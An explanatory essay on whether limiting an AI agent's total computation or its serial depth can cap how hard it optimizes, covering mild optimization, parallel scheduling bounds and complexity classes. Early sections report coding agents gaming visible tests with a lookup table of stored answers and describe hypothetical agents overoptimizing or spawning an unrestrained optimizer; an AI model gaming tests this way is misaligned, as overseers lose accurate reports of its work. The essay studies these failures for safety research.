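# Total computation and serial depth as limits on how strongly an AI system can optimize

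## Why limit an agent's computation, and what "computation" could mean

The size of a computation can be measured by its total work or its serial depth. Total work is the number of elementary operations performed across all processors. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. The two can differ enormously. For example, adding up a million separate shopping bills takes a lot of work but very little depth, because each bill can be added up independently. Computer scientists have studied this difference for decades, mostly because it determines which programs run faster on more machines.

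The difference also matters for AI safety. In this field, an agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers who worry about agents pursuing their goals too hard have sometimes suggested limiting how much an agent computes, or how long it computes, as if these were the same limit, but they are different.

### The worry about searching too hard

Designers give an agent a target, such as a score to raise or a set of tests to pass. The target nearly always simplifies what they want. An agent that searches more plans and ranks them more finely has more chances to find one that meets the target but defeats its purpose.

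The usual example comes from *Mild optimization*, an entry on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Someone asks a very capable system to paint one car pink. They want it to paint the car and stop, but a system that optimizes as hard as it can, searching for whatever scores highest, ends up filling the galaxies with pink cars because it can always raise its car-painting score slightly.

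Rewording the request so that a second pink car adds nothing to the score does not remove the incentive to make more. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The system can never be completely certain that the first car is pink, so it still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, and a galaxy of pink cars above both. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* makes the same point with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, which has orders to fill a cauldron by one o'clock. The orders set a deadline but do not limit the number of buckets. Because the broomstick's cameras might be faulty, another bucket always makes it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full, so the broomstick keeps pouring and the workshop floods.

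A designer could instead have the agent accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The broomstick could then stop early, but it wouldn't have to, because flooding the workshop also meets that threshold. So does building a second agent that maximizes without restraint.

A small version of the same failure turns up in ordinary software work. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (AI systems that write and test programs) thirty programming tasks. The agents worked to pass a visible set of tests, and a hidden set checked whether the same features worked in combination. On one task, writing a C compiler, the search produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the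 visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search chose the table because it ranked candidates by their scores on the visible tests.

This fits the definition of overoptimization in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026): the measured score goes up while independently assessed performance goes down. More searching did not reliably fix the problem. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between visible and hidden scores as the agents kept refining their programs, and in the worst cases the gap often widened.

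Still, "the harder it searches, the more harm it does" is a tendency and no more than that. In the same experiments stronger models had smaller gaps than weaker ones, and deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. A good deal depends on how badly the target fits the intention. The trouble is that designers can't easily tell this beforehand. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization of a flawed target turns harmful, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. (Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.)

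### Mild optimization

Mild optimization is the aim of building an agent that achieves its goal well enough without searching for ever more extreme ways to do so. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, listed it as one of eight open problems. They imagined a system that is told to make only 1,000 paperclips and then uses all its resources to make sure it really did. They wanted plans that were "clever enough but not 'maximally clever.'"

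They pointed out that many AI systems of the time were already mild, simply because they lacked the resources and ability to be anything else. This mildness fades as systems improve. As an example of deliberate restraint, they noted that makers of computer games often cap the computer opponent's search depth, the number of moves it looks ahead, so that a human player has a chance. The designers want a game that is challenging but not hopeless, which is hard to write down as a score, so they weaken the search instead.

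One could try to do the same for agents in general by penalizing an agent for optimizing too hard, but Taylor and colleagues wrote that "it is not yet clear how to measure optimization." They knew of measures of something like the capacity to optimize, but of nobody who had tried to use one to limit an agent's optimization.

Optimization strength can be measured informally by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent reached. An agent has hardly optimized if one in ten outcomes would be as good, and has optimized hard if only one in a billion would. Theorists usually measure this in bits. Taylor had earlier proposed a design, the quantilizer, that sets a similar fraction directly. It ranks the available actions and picks one at random from, say, the best 1%, instead of taking the very best. The difficulty is choosing a pool of actions such that a random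 draw from the whole pool is safe and a random draw from its top 1% gets the job done.

Optimization strength, defined this way, describes outcomes, regardless of how much computation produced them. A lucky guess can reach a one-in-a-billion outcome with almost no computation, and a badly written search can run for a year and find something mediocre.

### Why a limit on computation looks natural

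Even so, an agent that regularly finds rare outcomes generally has to search for them rather than rely on luck, and searching takes computation. Engineers can measure computation, but nobody has a practical way to count all the outcomes an agent might have brought about. Arbital already includes a limit of this kind when it defines a task as a goal that an agent can fully satisfy in a bounded region of space, in limited time and with "a limited amount of effort". Taylor and colleagues thought that one might tune a system's capabilities until it could only achieve good-enough results, provided that it could not modify itself or hand its computation to something in the outside world.

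That proviso matters because, as Arbital notes, the agent might need very little effort to build a second, ruthless optimizer. A sensible accounting therefore has to include any optimization the agent starts elsewhere.

A limit on computation can keep an agent away from outcomes that take a long search to find, but it doesn't protect against harmful plans that are easy to find. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a simplified score gives the same mark to behaviors of very different worth, and how training then pushes a system toward the worthless ones because they need less computation to score well. The fake compiler, for example, was less than half the length of the real one. Taylor and colleagues raised a related point about agents that accept the first good-enough plan. The first plan such an agent considers for making 1,234,567 paperclips might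 be to make as many as physically possible.

A designer who still wants a limit has to say what it applies to, and proposals tend to be vague about this. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends that AI aim for "enough" and mentions "compute budgets" as one way to do this. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) subtracts a penalty for planning effort from an agent's reward, where effort may be "iterations or search time", which are different quantities.

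### A thousand clerks for an hour

An operation is one elementary calculation, such as adding two numbers. A processor here means a device that carries out operations one at a time. The chips that run AI systems contain thousands of small processors working in parallel, and a data center contains thousands of these chips.

Suppose we replace the processors with clerks using pencils. One office employs a thousand clerks for an hour, and another employs one clerk for a thousand hours. If all the clerks are equally quick, both offices do the same total work, a thousand clerk-hours of sums. But the lone clerk can reach a much greater serial depth, by carrying out a thousand hours of steps that each start from the answer to the last, while no chain of steps in the big office can run longer than an hour.

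Whether the difference between total computation and serial depth matters depends on the task. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles together may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle. Extra processors speed up the easy puzzles, because many of the blanks can be filled independently, but they do little for the hard puzzle, where each blank depends on the others.

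Now suppose a supervisor fears what the clerks might come up with and limits them to one hour. The lone clerk has to stop with 999 hours of work left, while the thousand clerks finish the job. If their office hires another thousand, it can do twice the work within the same limit. This is a time budget, which limits elapsed time however many processors are running. The supervisor could instead set a work budget of a thousand clerk-hours. That would treat both offices alike, but it would let the lone clerk use all thousand hours on one very long chain of reasoning.

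Chess programmers routinely distinguish these limits. python-chess' *UCI engine communication*, the manual for a widely used chess library, describes how to limit an engine's search by depth, by time or by nodes, which are the positions the engine examines. An engine with one second to move can examine more positions on sixty-four processors than on one. If the limit is a million positions instead, extra processors only make it finish sooner. Search depth counts moves ahead on the board, as in the example of the weakened game opponents. It differs from serial depth because looking ten moves ahead may involve millions of positions, and separate processors can examine many of them at once.

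Liu and colleagues complain that machine learning research on how AI improves with scale commonly reports computation as a single total, which treats parallel and serial computation as interchangeable.

### The same distinction inside a language model

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and most AI agents. A language model is a neural network, which does a very large amount of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, performs many operations on them in parallel, and passes the results to the next layer. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one token. To write a sentence, the model makes one forward pass after another, each time taking everything it has written so far as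 input.

Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each layer of a transformer can draw on information from many positions in a text at once, whereas older designs passed it along word by word. This parallel processing suits chips with thousands of processors. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) notes that a transformer does vast parallel computation but only limited serial computation, except when it uses chain of thought.

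Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back before it answers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, compares it to a scratch pad whose contents go back through all the layers to produce the next step. Within one forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a later layer's result can return to the earlier layers only as written text. This is why Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, say that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps in a transformer has to pass through the chain of thought at some point. The scratch pad also lets the model work through a longer series of steps than one forward pass allows, with each step building on the last.

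The number of layers is only a rough guide to the number of steps in a forward pass, because some newer designs run the same layers several times. Kahn reports that OpenAI's Astra does this in part of its network, though the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka cautioned that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. The change in depth seems modest so far. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

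An operator can therefore increase the computation a language model uses in two ways. A longer chain of thought adds serial depth and some total work. Running a thousand copies in parallel multiplies the total work by a thousand without lengthening any single chain. A designer who wants to keep an agent mild by limiting its computation needs to know whether total work or serial depth bounds how strongly it can optimize, measured by how rare an outcome it can reach. The designer also needs to know how much more an agent could optimize by using more processors if only its time were limited.

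## Total work and serial depth defined

In a diagram of a computation, each dot represents an operation, and an arrow runs from one dot to another wherever the second operation needs the first one's result. The arrows never form a loop, because no operation can wait for its own result. Total work, W, is the number of dots. Serial depth, D, is the number of dots on the longest path that follows the arrows. *Introduction to Algorithms* (Cormen, Leiserson and colleagues, 2009), a standard textbook, defines both this way for operations that each take one unit of time, but calls depth "span".

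For example, suppose an agent scores each of 1,024 candidate plans by simulating it for 50 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. It then finds the best plan by a knockout, comparing the plans in pairs, keeping the higher scorer of each pair, and repeating with the winners until one is left. If each simulation step and each comparison counts as one operation, the simulations take 1,024 × 50 = 51,200 operations. The knockout takes 1,023, because each comparison eliminates one plan and all but one must be eliminated. The total work W is therefore 52,223. The longest path runs through the 50 steps of one simulation and then one comparison in each of ten rounds, so the serial depth D is 60.

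Suppose the agent works on a single plan instead. It still runs 1,024 simulations of 50 steps, but each one starts from the result of the last. This takes 51,200 operations, slightly fewer than before, but they all lie on one path. The depth is therefore also 51,200, about 850 times that of the search.

We can calculate the work and depth of a larger computation from its parts, without drawing the diagram. If one part has to finish before another starts, the total work is the sum of their work and the total depth is the sum of their depths. If two parts can run side by side, the total work is still the sum, but the total depth is the depth of the deeper part.

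The ratio W/D is the computation's parallelism. It is the average number of operations available for each step along the longest path, and also the largest speedup that extra processors can give. The parallelism is about 870 for the search and 1 for the chain of simulations.

### How long a computation takes on P processors

T_P is the number of steps a computation takes on P processors, if each processor carries out one operation per step. P processors can carry out at most P of the W operations in a step, so T_P ≥ W/P. The D operations on the longest path have to be done one at a time, however many processors there are, so T_P ≥ D. By the first limit, the search needs at least 52,223/64 steps on 64 processors, which rounds up to 816.

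An upper limit comes from a simple rule for assigning operations to processors. Call an operation ready once all the results it needs exist. At every step, run as many ready operations as there are processors, and never mind which ones. Computer scientists call this a greedy schedule, and it always satisfies

T_P ≤ W/P + D.

The proof sorts the steps into two kinds.

1. In a full step, all P processors are busy, so P operations get done. There are only W operations, so there can be at most W/P full steps.
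2. In a short step, fewer than P operations are ready, so the schedule runs every one of them. Look at any longest path through the operations that were still unfinished when the step began. Its first operation must have been ready. Had it been waiting for some other unfinished operation, adding that one to the front would have made a longer path. So every longest path loses its first operation, and the remaining depth falls by one. The depth starts at D and never rises, so there can be at most D short steps.
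3. Every step is either full or short, so the total is at most W/P + D.

For the search on 64 processors, the formula gives a little under 876 steps, so the shortest possible time is between 816 and 876 steps. A straightforward schedule takes 821. The agent simulates 64 plans at a time, in 16 batches of 50 steps, and then spends 21 steps on the knockout, whose early rounds have more comparisons than there are processors. With 1,024 processors the search takes 60 steps, and adding more doesn't shorten it. The chain of simulations takes 51,200 steps however many processors are available.

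A greedy schedule also takes at most twice as many steps as the best possible schedule. Any schedule needs at least W/P steps and at least D steps, and the greedyschedule's upper bound, W/P + D, is at most twice the larger of those two numbers.

The result goes back to two papers. Graham's *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966) made the central observation that whenever one processor is idle, another is working on a task from one particular chain. Brent's *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) took a schedule for unlimited processors and ran each of its steps in batches of P, which gives the slightly tighter limit D + (W − D)/P.

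Graham's "anomalies" are cases in which adding processors makes a set of tasks finish later. This can happen when the tasks differ in length and the processors pick them from a fixed priority list, because the extra processors change which tasks start first. Graham proved that the new finishing time is always less than double the original.

Cormen and colleagues illustrate the use of these formulas with a story about a chess program, using simplified timings. The developers were testing the program on 32 processors but planned to run it on 512. They found a change that cut the time on a benchmark from 65 seconds to 40. The change halved the work, from 2,048 processor-seconds to 1,024, but raised the depth from 1 second to 8. On 512 processors, W/P + D comes to 5 seconds for the old version and 10 for the new one, so the developers dropped the change.

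### The depth of an algorithm and the depth of a problem

The diagram describes one algorithm for a job. A different algorithm for the same job can have a very different depth, and intuition is unreliable for judging which jobs must be done serially.

The standard example is the running total, such as the bank balance after each of a list of deposits and withdrawals. The obvious method adds each entry to the balance before it. Each addition needs the result of the previous one, so 1,024 entries make a chain of 1,023 additions. In *Data Parallel Algorithms*, Hillis and Steele (1986) acknowledge that this looks "inherently serial" but give a method that takes ten rounds of parallel additions.

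The list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 takes three rounds. In the first round, every entry simultaneously adds the number one place to its left, which gives 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 14, 11, 8. Each entry is now the sum of up to two of the original numbers. In any round, an entry with nothing far enough to its left stays the same. In the second round, every entry adds the number two places to its left, which gives 3, 4, 8, 9, 11, 19, 17, 22, and each entry now covers up to four of the original numbers. In the third round, every entry adds the number four places to its left, which gives the running totals 3, 4, 8, 9, 14, 23, 25, 31. The maximum number of originals an entry can cover doubles every round, so a list of 1,024 numbers needs ten rounds.

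The price is extra work, because many of the additions overlap. de Wolff, in *Work & Span*, a university lecture, describes a cheaper method. It adds neighbors together in pairs, finds the running totals of the half-length list of pairs by the same method, and then fills in the gaps with one more round of additions. For 1,024 entries the three methods compare like this:

| Method | Total work (additions) | Serial depth (rounds) |
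|---|---|---|
| One entry after another | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Doubling jumps | 9,217 | 10 |
| Pairing neighbors | 2,036 | 19 |

Pairing neighbors cuts the depth by a factor of more than fifty for about twice the work. Some other ways of reducing depth add much more work. *Towards True Work-Efficiency in Parallel Derandomization* (2025) recounts that theorists of the early 1980s prioritized low depth and accepted very large increases in work to get it. From the late 1980s they focused more and more on work, since an algorithm that does a thousand times as many operations needs about a thousand processors just to match the speed of one processor running the plain version.

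Computing the running totals takes at least ten rounds if we add only two numbers at a time. After one round a result can depend on at most two of the original entries, after two rounds on at most four, and after i rounds on at most 2^i. The last balance depends on all 1,024 entries, so it needs at least ten rounds. The same argument applies to the knockout among 1,024 plans. The ten-round minimum is therefore a property of these problems and not just of one algorithm. Proving such a minimum is harder than counting the steps in one algorithm, because the proof has to rule out every possible method. For some problems, computer scientists expect that no shallow algorithm exists.

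Adding processors does not shorten the diagram for the chain of simulations, but a different, shorter diagram might produce the same result. Running totals have such a shortcut because a single number, the sum, summarizes a whole block of entries. Blocks of simulation steps usually have no such compact summary.

Researchers developed a method for recurrent neural networks that sometimes gets around this. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state at each item, and many researchers thought they were inherently sequential. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes how to guess all the states at once, approximate each update near the guess by a linear one, solve the resulting linear chain with the running-total trick, and repeat until the guesses are right. *Predictability Enables Parallelization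 of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) showed that if small disturbances die out, the depth for T steps grows only like the square of log T. If disturbances grow, as in chaotic systems, the guesses improve too slowly for the method to be worthwhile. The method also does far more work. According to *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025), the work in each repetition grows with the cube of the number of values in the state, which makes the method impractical for large states.

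The agent could need fewer than 51,200 steps if the simulated world is predictable and small enough. Otherwise, the agent has to take all of them in order.

### Limiting one quantity and not the other

Every operation on the longest path is part of the whole computation, so D can never exceed W. A cap on total work is therefore also a cap on serial depth. For example, an agent allowed 52,223 operations cannot carry out a chain of 52,224. But this cap on depth is loose, since it allows both the search over plans, at depth 60, and the chain of simulations, at depth 51,200.

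A cap on depth does not cap total work. Suppose the designer caps only depth, at 70. The agent can run twenty knockout rounds after its 50 simulation steps, which is enough to compare 1,048,576 plans. Increasing depth from 60 to 70 raises total work about a thousandfold, from about 52,000 operations to about 53 million. If the agent only has to list the scores, without picking a winner, depth stays at 50 for any number of plans.

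A cap on depth also limits total work when every operation takes at most two inputs and everything feeds into one final answer. A computation of depth D can then contain at most 2^D − 1 operations that affect the answer. For a depth of 60, that is more than a billion billion operations, so the limit has no practical effect.

Rearranging T_P ≥ W/P gives W ≤ P × T_P, so the limit on work done in a fixed time T_P is proportional to the number of processors P. This is why the office of a thousand clerks could do twice as much work in an hour by doubling its staff.

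### Amdahl's law

The best-known statement about the limits of parallel computing predates the standard form of the greedy bound and concerns a simpler case. Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that the future of computing lay in connecting many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in practice were for managing data, and this work seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought that a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The upper limit was therefore five to seven times the speed of sequential processing.

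The general formula, now called Amdahl's law, divides a program into a fraction s that has to run serially and a remainder that any number of processors can share perfectly. The speedup on P processors is then

1 / (s + (1 − s)/P).

As P grows, the speedup approaches 1/s. If a tenth of the program is serial, adding processors can never make it more than ten times as fast. This is the same limit as T_P ≥ D, applied to a program whose depth comes almost entirely from its serial part. The parallelism of such a program is 1/s.

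Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same while the number of processors grows. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that hardly anyone outside academic research uses computers that way. People who get a bigger machine run a bigger problem, such as a simulation on a finer grid, sized to finish in the time they have. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories had three physics programs with serial fractions between 0.4% and 0.8%. On 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula limits such programs to speedups of about 110 to 200. The group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 because it let the parallel part of each problem grow with the machine while the serial part stayed about the same size.

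Amdahl's law and Gustafson's figures are consistent. The law describes how soon a fixed amount of work can finish, and the figures describe how much work fits into a fixed time. For an agent with a deadline, the relevant quantity is how much work fits into the time available, which keeps growing with the number of processors as long as the agent has more candidates to try.

### What the model leaves out

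These definitions assume that only operations take time. Brent says his analysis ignores the time needed to fetch data, store results and pass messages between processors. Cormen and colleagues also ignore the time spent deciding which processor does what, which they say is usually small when a computation has plenty of parallelism.

These things slow down real machines. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would deliver about 1.8 times the performance of one, because they would sometimes delay each other when reading from it. *GraphPerf-RT* (2025), a system for predicting the running times of parallel programs, adds some modern causes of delay: processors compete for the small, fast memory on the chip, and chips change their clock speed or slow down when they get hot.

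These omissions mostly tend to make the model overstate how much an agent gains from extra processors, especially when the processors have to exchange a lot of data. Waiting for data doesn't change the number of operations in a computation or the length of its longest chain, so the two lower limits on finishing time still hold, but it can make the machine finish well after W/P + D. Scoring independent plans is affected less than most work, since each simulation uses no data from the others until the knockout begins.

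## Problems that more processors do not speed up

Running totals look serial but have a shallow algorithm. Long simulations usually look serial too, and for many of them nobody has found one. Whether one could exist is a precise question in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. For a large group of problems, most theorists think no shallow algorithm exists, although nobody has proved it.

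### Circuits and the classes P, NC and TC0

A circuit represents a computation as a network of gates, each of which takes in bits (0s and 1s) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The number of gates, called the circuit's size, is its total work, and the circuit's depth is its serial depth.

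A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for every input length n takes a family of circuits, one per length. Theorists study how fast the circuits' size and depth grow with n. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, and polylogarithmic if it stays below some fixed power of log n. For a million inputs, log n is about 20 and its square is about 400, so a circuit of polylogarithmic depth can stay shallow even when the input is large.

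P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a polynomial number of steps. NC ("Nick's class", after Nick Pippenger) is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can solve. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can evaluate a polynomial-size circuit one gate at a time.

TC0 allows only circuits whose depth does not grow with n, but it has stronger gates. They can take any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A majority gate can decide a vote among a million people in one step, whereas gates with two inputs need at least 20 steps. TC0 matters for language models because, under certain assumptions, a TC0 circuit can compute one forward pass of a transformer.

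NC1, the class just above TC0, contains problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and depth proportional to log n. A typical one is working out where each of five cups ends up after n shuffles. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one, so repeatedly combining neighboring shuffles in pairs gives the answer in about log n rounds. Liu and colleagues argue that solving it in a constant number of rounds would effectively require a memorized table of every possible sequence of shuffles. Each shuffle can rearrange the cups in 120 ways, so the table for just 20 shuffles would have more than 10^41 entries.

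The definitions also require a simple procedure for generating each circuit in the family. Otherwise, as Liu and colleagues point out, a designer could use an enormous computation to find a small circuit, then count only the computation done by that circuit.

### The circuit value problem

The standard example of a serial problem is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output bit given a description of the circuit and its input bits. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates one at a time, each after the gates it depends on. This takes polynomial time, so the problem is in P. We can also evaluate shallow circuits quickly in parallel, layer by layer, so the difficult cases are deep circuits.

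A method for evaluating arbitrary circuits in polylogarithmic depth, however deep the circuits are, would also solve every problem in P in polylogarithmic depth. Any polynomial-time program for one processor can be turned into a circuit. One row of wires holds the contents of the program's memory at the start, the next row holds the contents after one step, and so on, with gates between the rows that carry out each step. Evaluating this circuit amounts to running the program. All the layers have the same wiring, so parallel machines can construct the circuit quickly and then use the method to evaluate it.

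A problem in P is P-complete if every problem in P can be translated into it using only a logarithmic amount of memory. Ladner proved in 1975 that the circuit value problem is P-complete, and theorists have since compiled a long list of others. If any of them is in NC, then NC equals P, and every problem that one processor can solve in polynomial time has a shallow circuit of polynomial size.

### What theorists have proved and what they assume

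Theorists assume that NC is smaller than P. The main evidence is that decades of work on parallel algorithms have not produced a shallow circuit for any P-complete problem. Liu and colleagues openly adopt this assumption and concede that their distinction between serial and parallel problems would be invalid without it.

AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026, so assumptions that were safe a year ago need checking. Lance Fortnow's post *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 6 release included a proof that randomness gives no extra power to computers with very little memory. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of operating on bits. Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, explains that this result gives no technique for separating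 the traditional complexity classes.

Fortnow's explanation also suggests that the question of whether NC equals P was still open on November 24. On that date he treated the equivalent of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary circuits as unproven. Proving it would mean showing that polynomial-size circuits of depth around (log n)² cannot count the solutions to certain hard puzzles. Counting them is at least as hard as any problem in P, so a proof that some problem in P has no polynomial-size circuits of polylogarithmic depth would imply this result. Whether TC0 equals NC1 also appears to be open, since none of the autumn's results that Fortnow or the theorist Scott Aaronson describes separates the two.

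Known lower bounds are far weaker than a proof would need. For problems such as deciding whether all the items in a list are different, theorists could previously prove only that circuit size must grow in proportion to the length of the list, n. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that OpenAI's model raised this bound to n times a power of log n. Experts disagree about how soon much stronger bounds will follow. The best-known question of this type is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", whereas Fortnow (2026), in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, expects never to see one.

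Researchers sometimes find a shallow algorithm for a problem after decades without one. One example is bipartite matching, the problem of deciding whether everyone in two groups can pair off with a willing partner from the other group. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a June 2026 proof that the problem is in NC, a question that had been open since the 1980s. However, matching was never known to be P-complete, and theorists already had fast parallel algorithms for it that used random numbers, so the proof is little evidence that problems like circuit value also have shallow algorithms.

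For one large family of computations, a big reduction in depth has been proved unconditionally. Suppose a polynomial, such as x³y + 2x, can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows at most polynomially with the input size n. If its degree (its highest total power, here 4) also grows at most polynomially with n, a circuit of depth proportional to (log n)² can compute it. The determinant of a matrix is one example, although students learn to calculate it by clearing one column after another.

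A problem outside NC may still run faster on more processors. One that takes n steps on one processor and at best √n steps on many would fall outside NC, even though a million steps would shrink to a thousand. Showing that a problem is P-complete therefore makes it unlikely that parallel machines can cut a million steps to a few hundred, but doesn't rule out a smaller, useful speedup.

### Trading depth for size

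Every problem has a shallow circuit if size doesn't matter. A designer can write out a lookup table with the right answer for every possible input. The circuit compares the input with all the rows at once and outputs the stored answer from the row that matches. An input of n bits needs 2^n rows, and two-input gates take about n rounds to combine the results into a single answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit size to a polynomial when they define the depth of a neural network, since otherwise any function would have depth of about n. With 300 input bits, the circuit is about 310 gates deep, but its table has more rows than the observable universe has atoms.

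The same trade can shorten a computation without replacing all of it. For example, the agent's chain of 51,200 simulation steps can be split into 1,024 blocks of 50 steps. Nobody knows in advance which state a block will start from, but if 20 bits describe the whole state of the simulated world, there are about a million possible states, and enough processors can simulate every block from all of them at once. This produces a table for each block that lists the final state for every starting state. Two neighboring tables can be combined by looking up each result of the first in the second, so ten rounds of combining pairs leave a single table for the whole chain.

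If each lookup counts as one operation, this method cuts the depth from 51,200 to 60 but raises the total work from 51,200 operations to about 55 billion. Every extra bit of state doubles the work. If the world has 1,000 bits of state, each block has about 10^301 possible starting points, which makes the method useless.

A long computation is inherently serial only if each step passes a lot of information to the next. A chain of a million gates that passes along only one bit is easy to shorten. Processors can split the chain into blocks, work out every block's output for both values of the incoming bit at the same time, and then combine these two-entry tables.

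Guessing can also replace serial steps with parallel work. Liu and colleagues note that one could generate an entire sequence of states at random and check all the steps simultaneously. However, the expected number of guesses before one passes grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

### Simulations

The Serial Scaling Hypothesis of Liu and colleagues is that problems like circuit value are common in practice, and that progress on reasoning, decision-making and modeling changing systems requires more serial computation as well as more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if it is in NC and inherently serial otherwise.

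A simple example is a cellular automaton called Rule 110. It starts with a row of cells, each black or white. A cell's color in the next row depends on its current color and the colors of its two neighbors, with one rule for each of the eight possible combinations. The problem is to find the color of a particular cell N rows later. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row.

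In the cellular automaton, the color of a cell ten rows later depends on 21 cells in the present row, so a table of about two million entries lets a program jump ten rows at a time. A million rows then take 100,000 jumps. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that prediction requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts", is therefore a little too strong. Still, the theory makes a shortcut to a few hundred steps unlikely, at least with a polynomial amount of work.

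The second example is predicting the positions of many colliding particles to a fixed precision. Fredkin and Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can act as logic gates. A method for predicting any arrangement of balls would therefore have to predict the output of any circuit built from them. But a program that keeps track of every ball can move the simulation forward one step with little computation. It needs a long chain of sequential steps only if it has lost track and has to replay everything since its last reliable observation.

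These results concern the hardest inputs, and typical inputs may be much easier. For example, if every cell in Rule 110 starts white, every cell stays white, so no simulation is needed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel algorithm might handle most cases that occur in practice. The guess-and-repeat method for recurrent networks already does this when the system is predictable.

### Decisions

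The most relevant case for AI agents is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting over time. At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which brings a reward and moves the agent to a new state, possibly at random. A policy is a rule for choosing the action in each state.

Liu and colleagues constructed Markov decision processes and proved that any approximately optimal policy for them is inherently serial. In such an environment, an agent with limited serial depth cannot reliably work out a nearly optimal action, even with very many processors. The proof shows that such environments exist, but not how common they are.

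Finding a good policy can also require serial computation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in Markov decision processes is P-complete. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that a neural network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

Planning is hard to parallelize when actions have random results. If each action has only one possible result, a planner can find the best one-step route between every pair of states, join these into the best two-step routes, then four-step routes, and so on. Ten doublings cover 1,024 steps. With random results, the best action depends on the average value of the states that might follow, and each state's value depends on the best action there. A summary of a block of steps would have to cover every possible set of values at the end of the block. The standard method instead works backward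 from the final step, one step at a time.

Accepting an approximate plan often reduces the serial depth required. Liu and colleagues mention that an agent can stop calculating future rewards after a certain number of steps. Suppose an agent values a reward 10% less for each step of delay. Rewards more than 100 steps away then count for less than a thirty-thousandth as much as immediate ones, so ignoring them loses very little. An agent that cares equally about the near and distant future can't ignore distant rewards in this way. And in the environments that Liu and colleagues constructed, even a nearly optimal policy still requires depth.

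### Problems that need too much total work

Planning is in P only if we measure the problem's size by the number of states the agent can be in. A realistic environment has far too many states to list. For problems outside P, total computation is usually the obstacle, and serial depth hardly matters.

Fortnow's example on Computational Complexity is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying every group. A circuit can check a single group by testing all 44,850 pairs at once and combining the results in 16 rounds. With three billion users there are about 2^7400 groups, so a circuit that checked them all simultaneously would have a depth of only about 7,400. No one could ever build it, because it would need at least 2^7400 gates.

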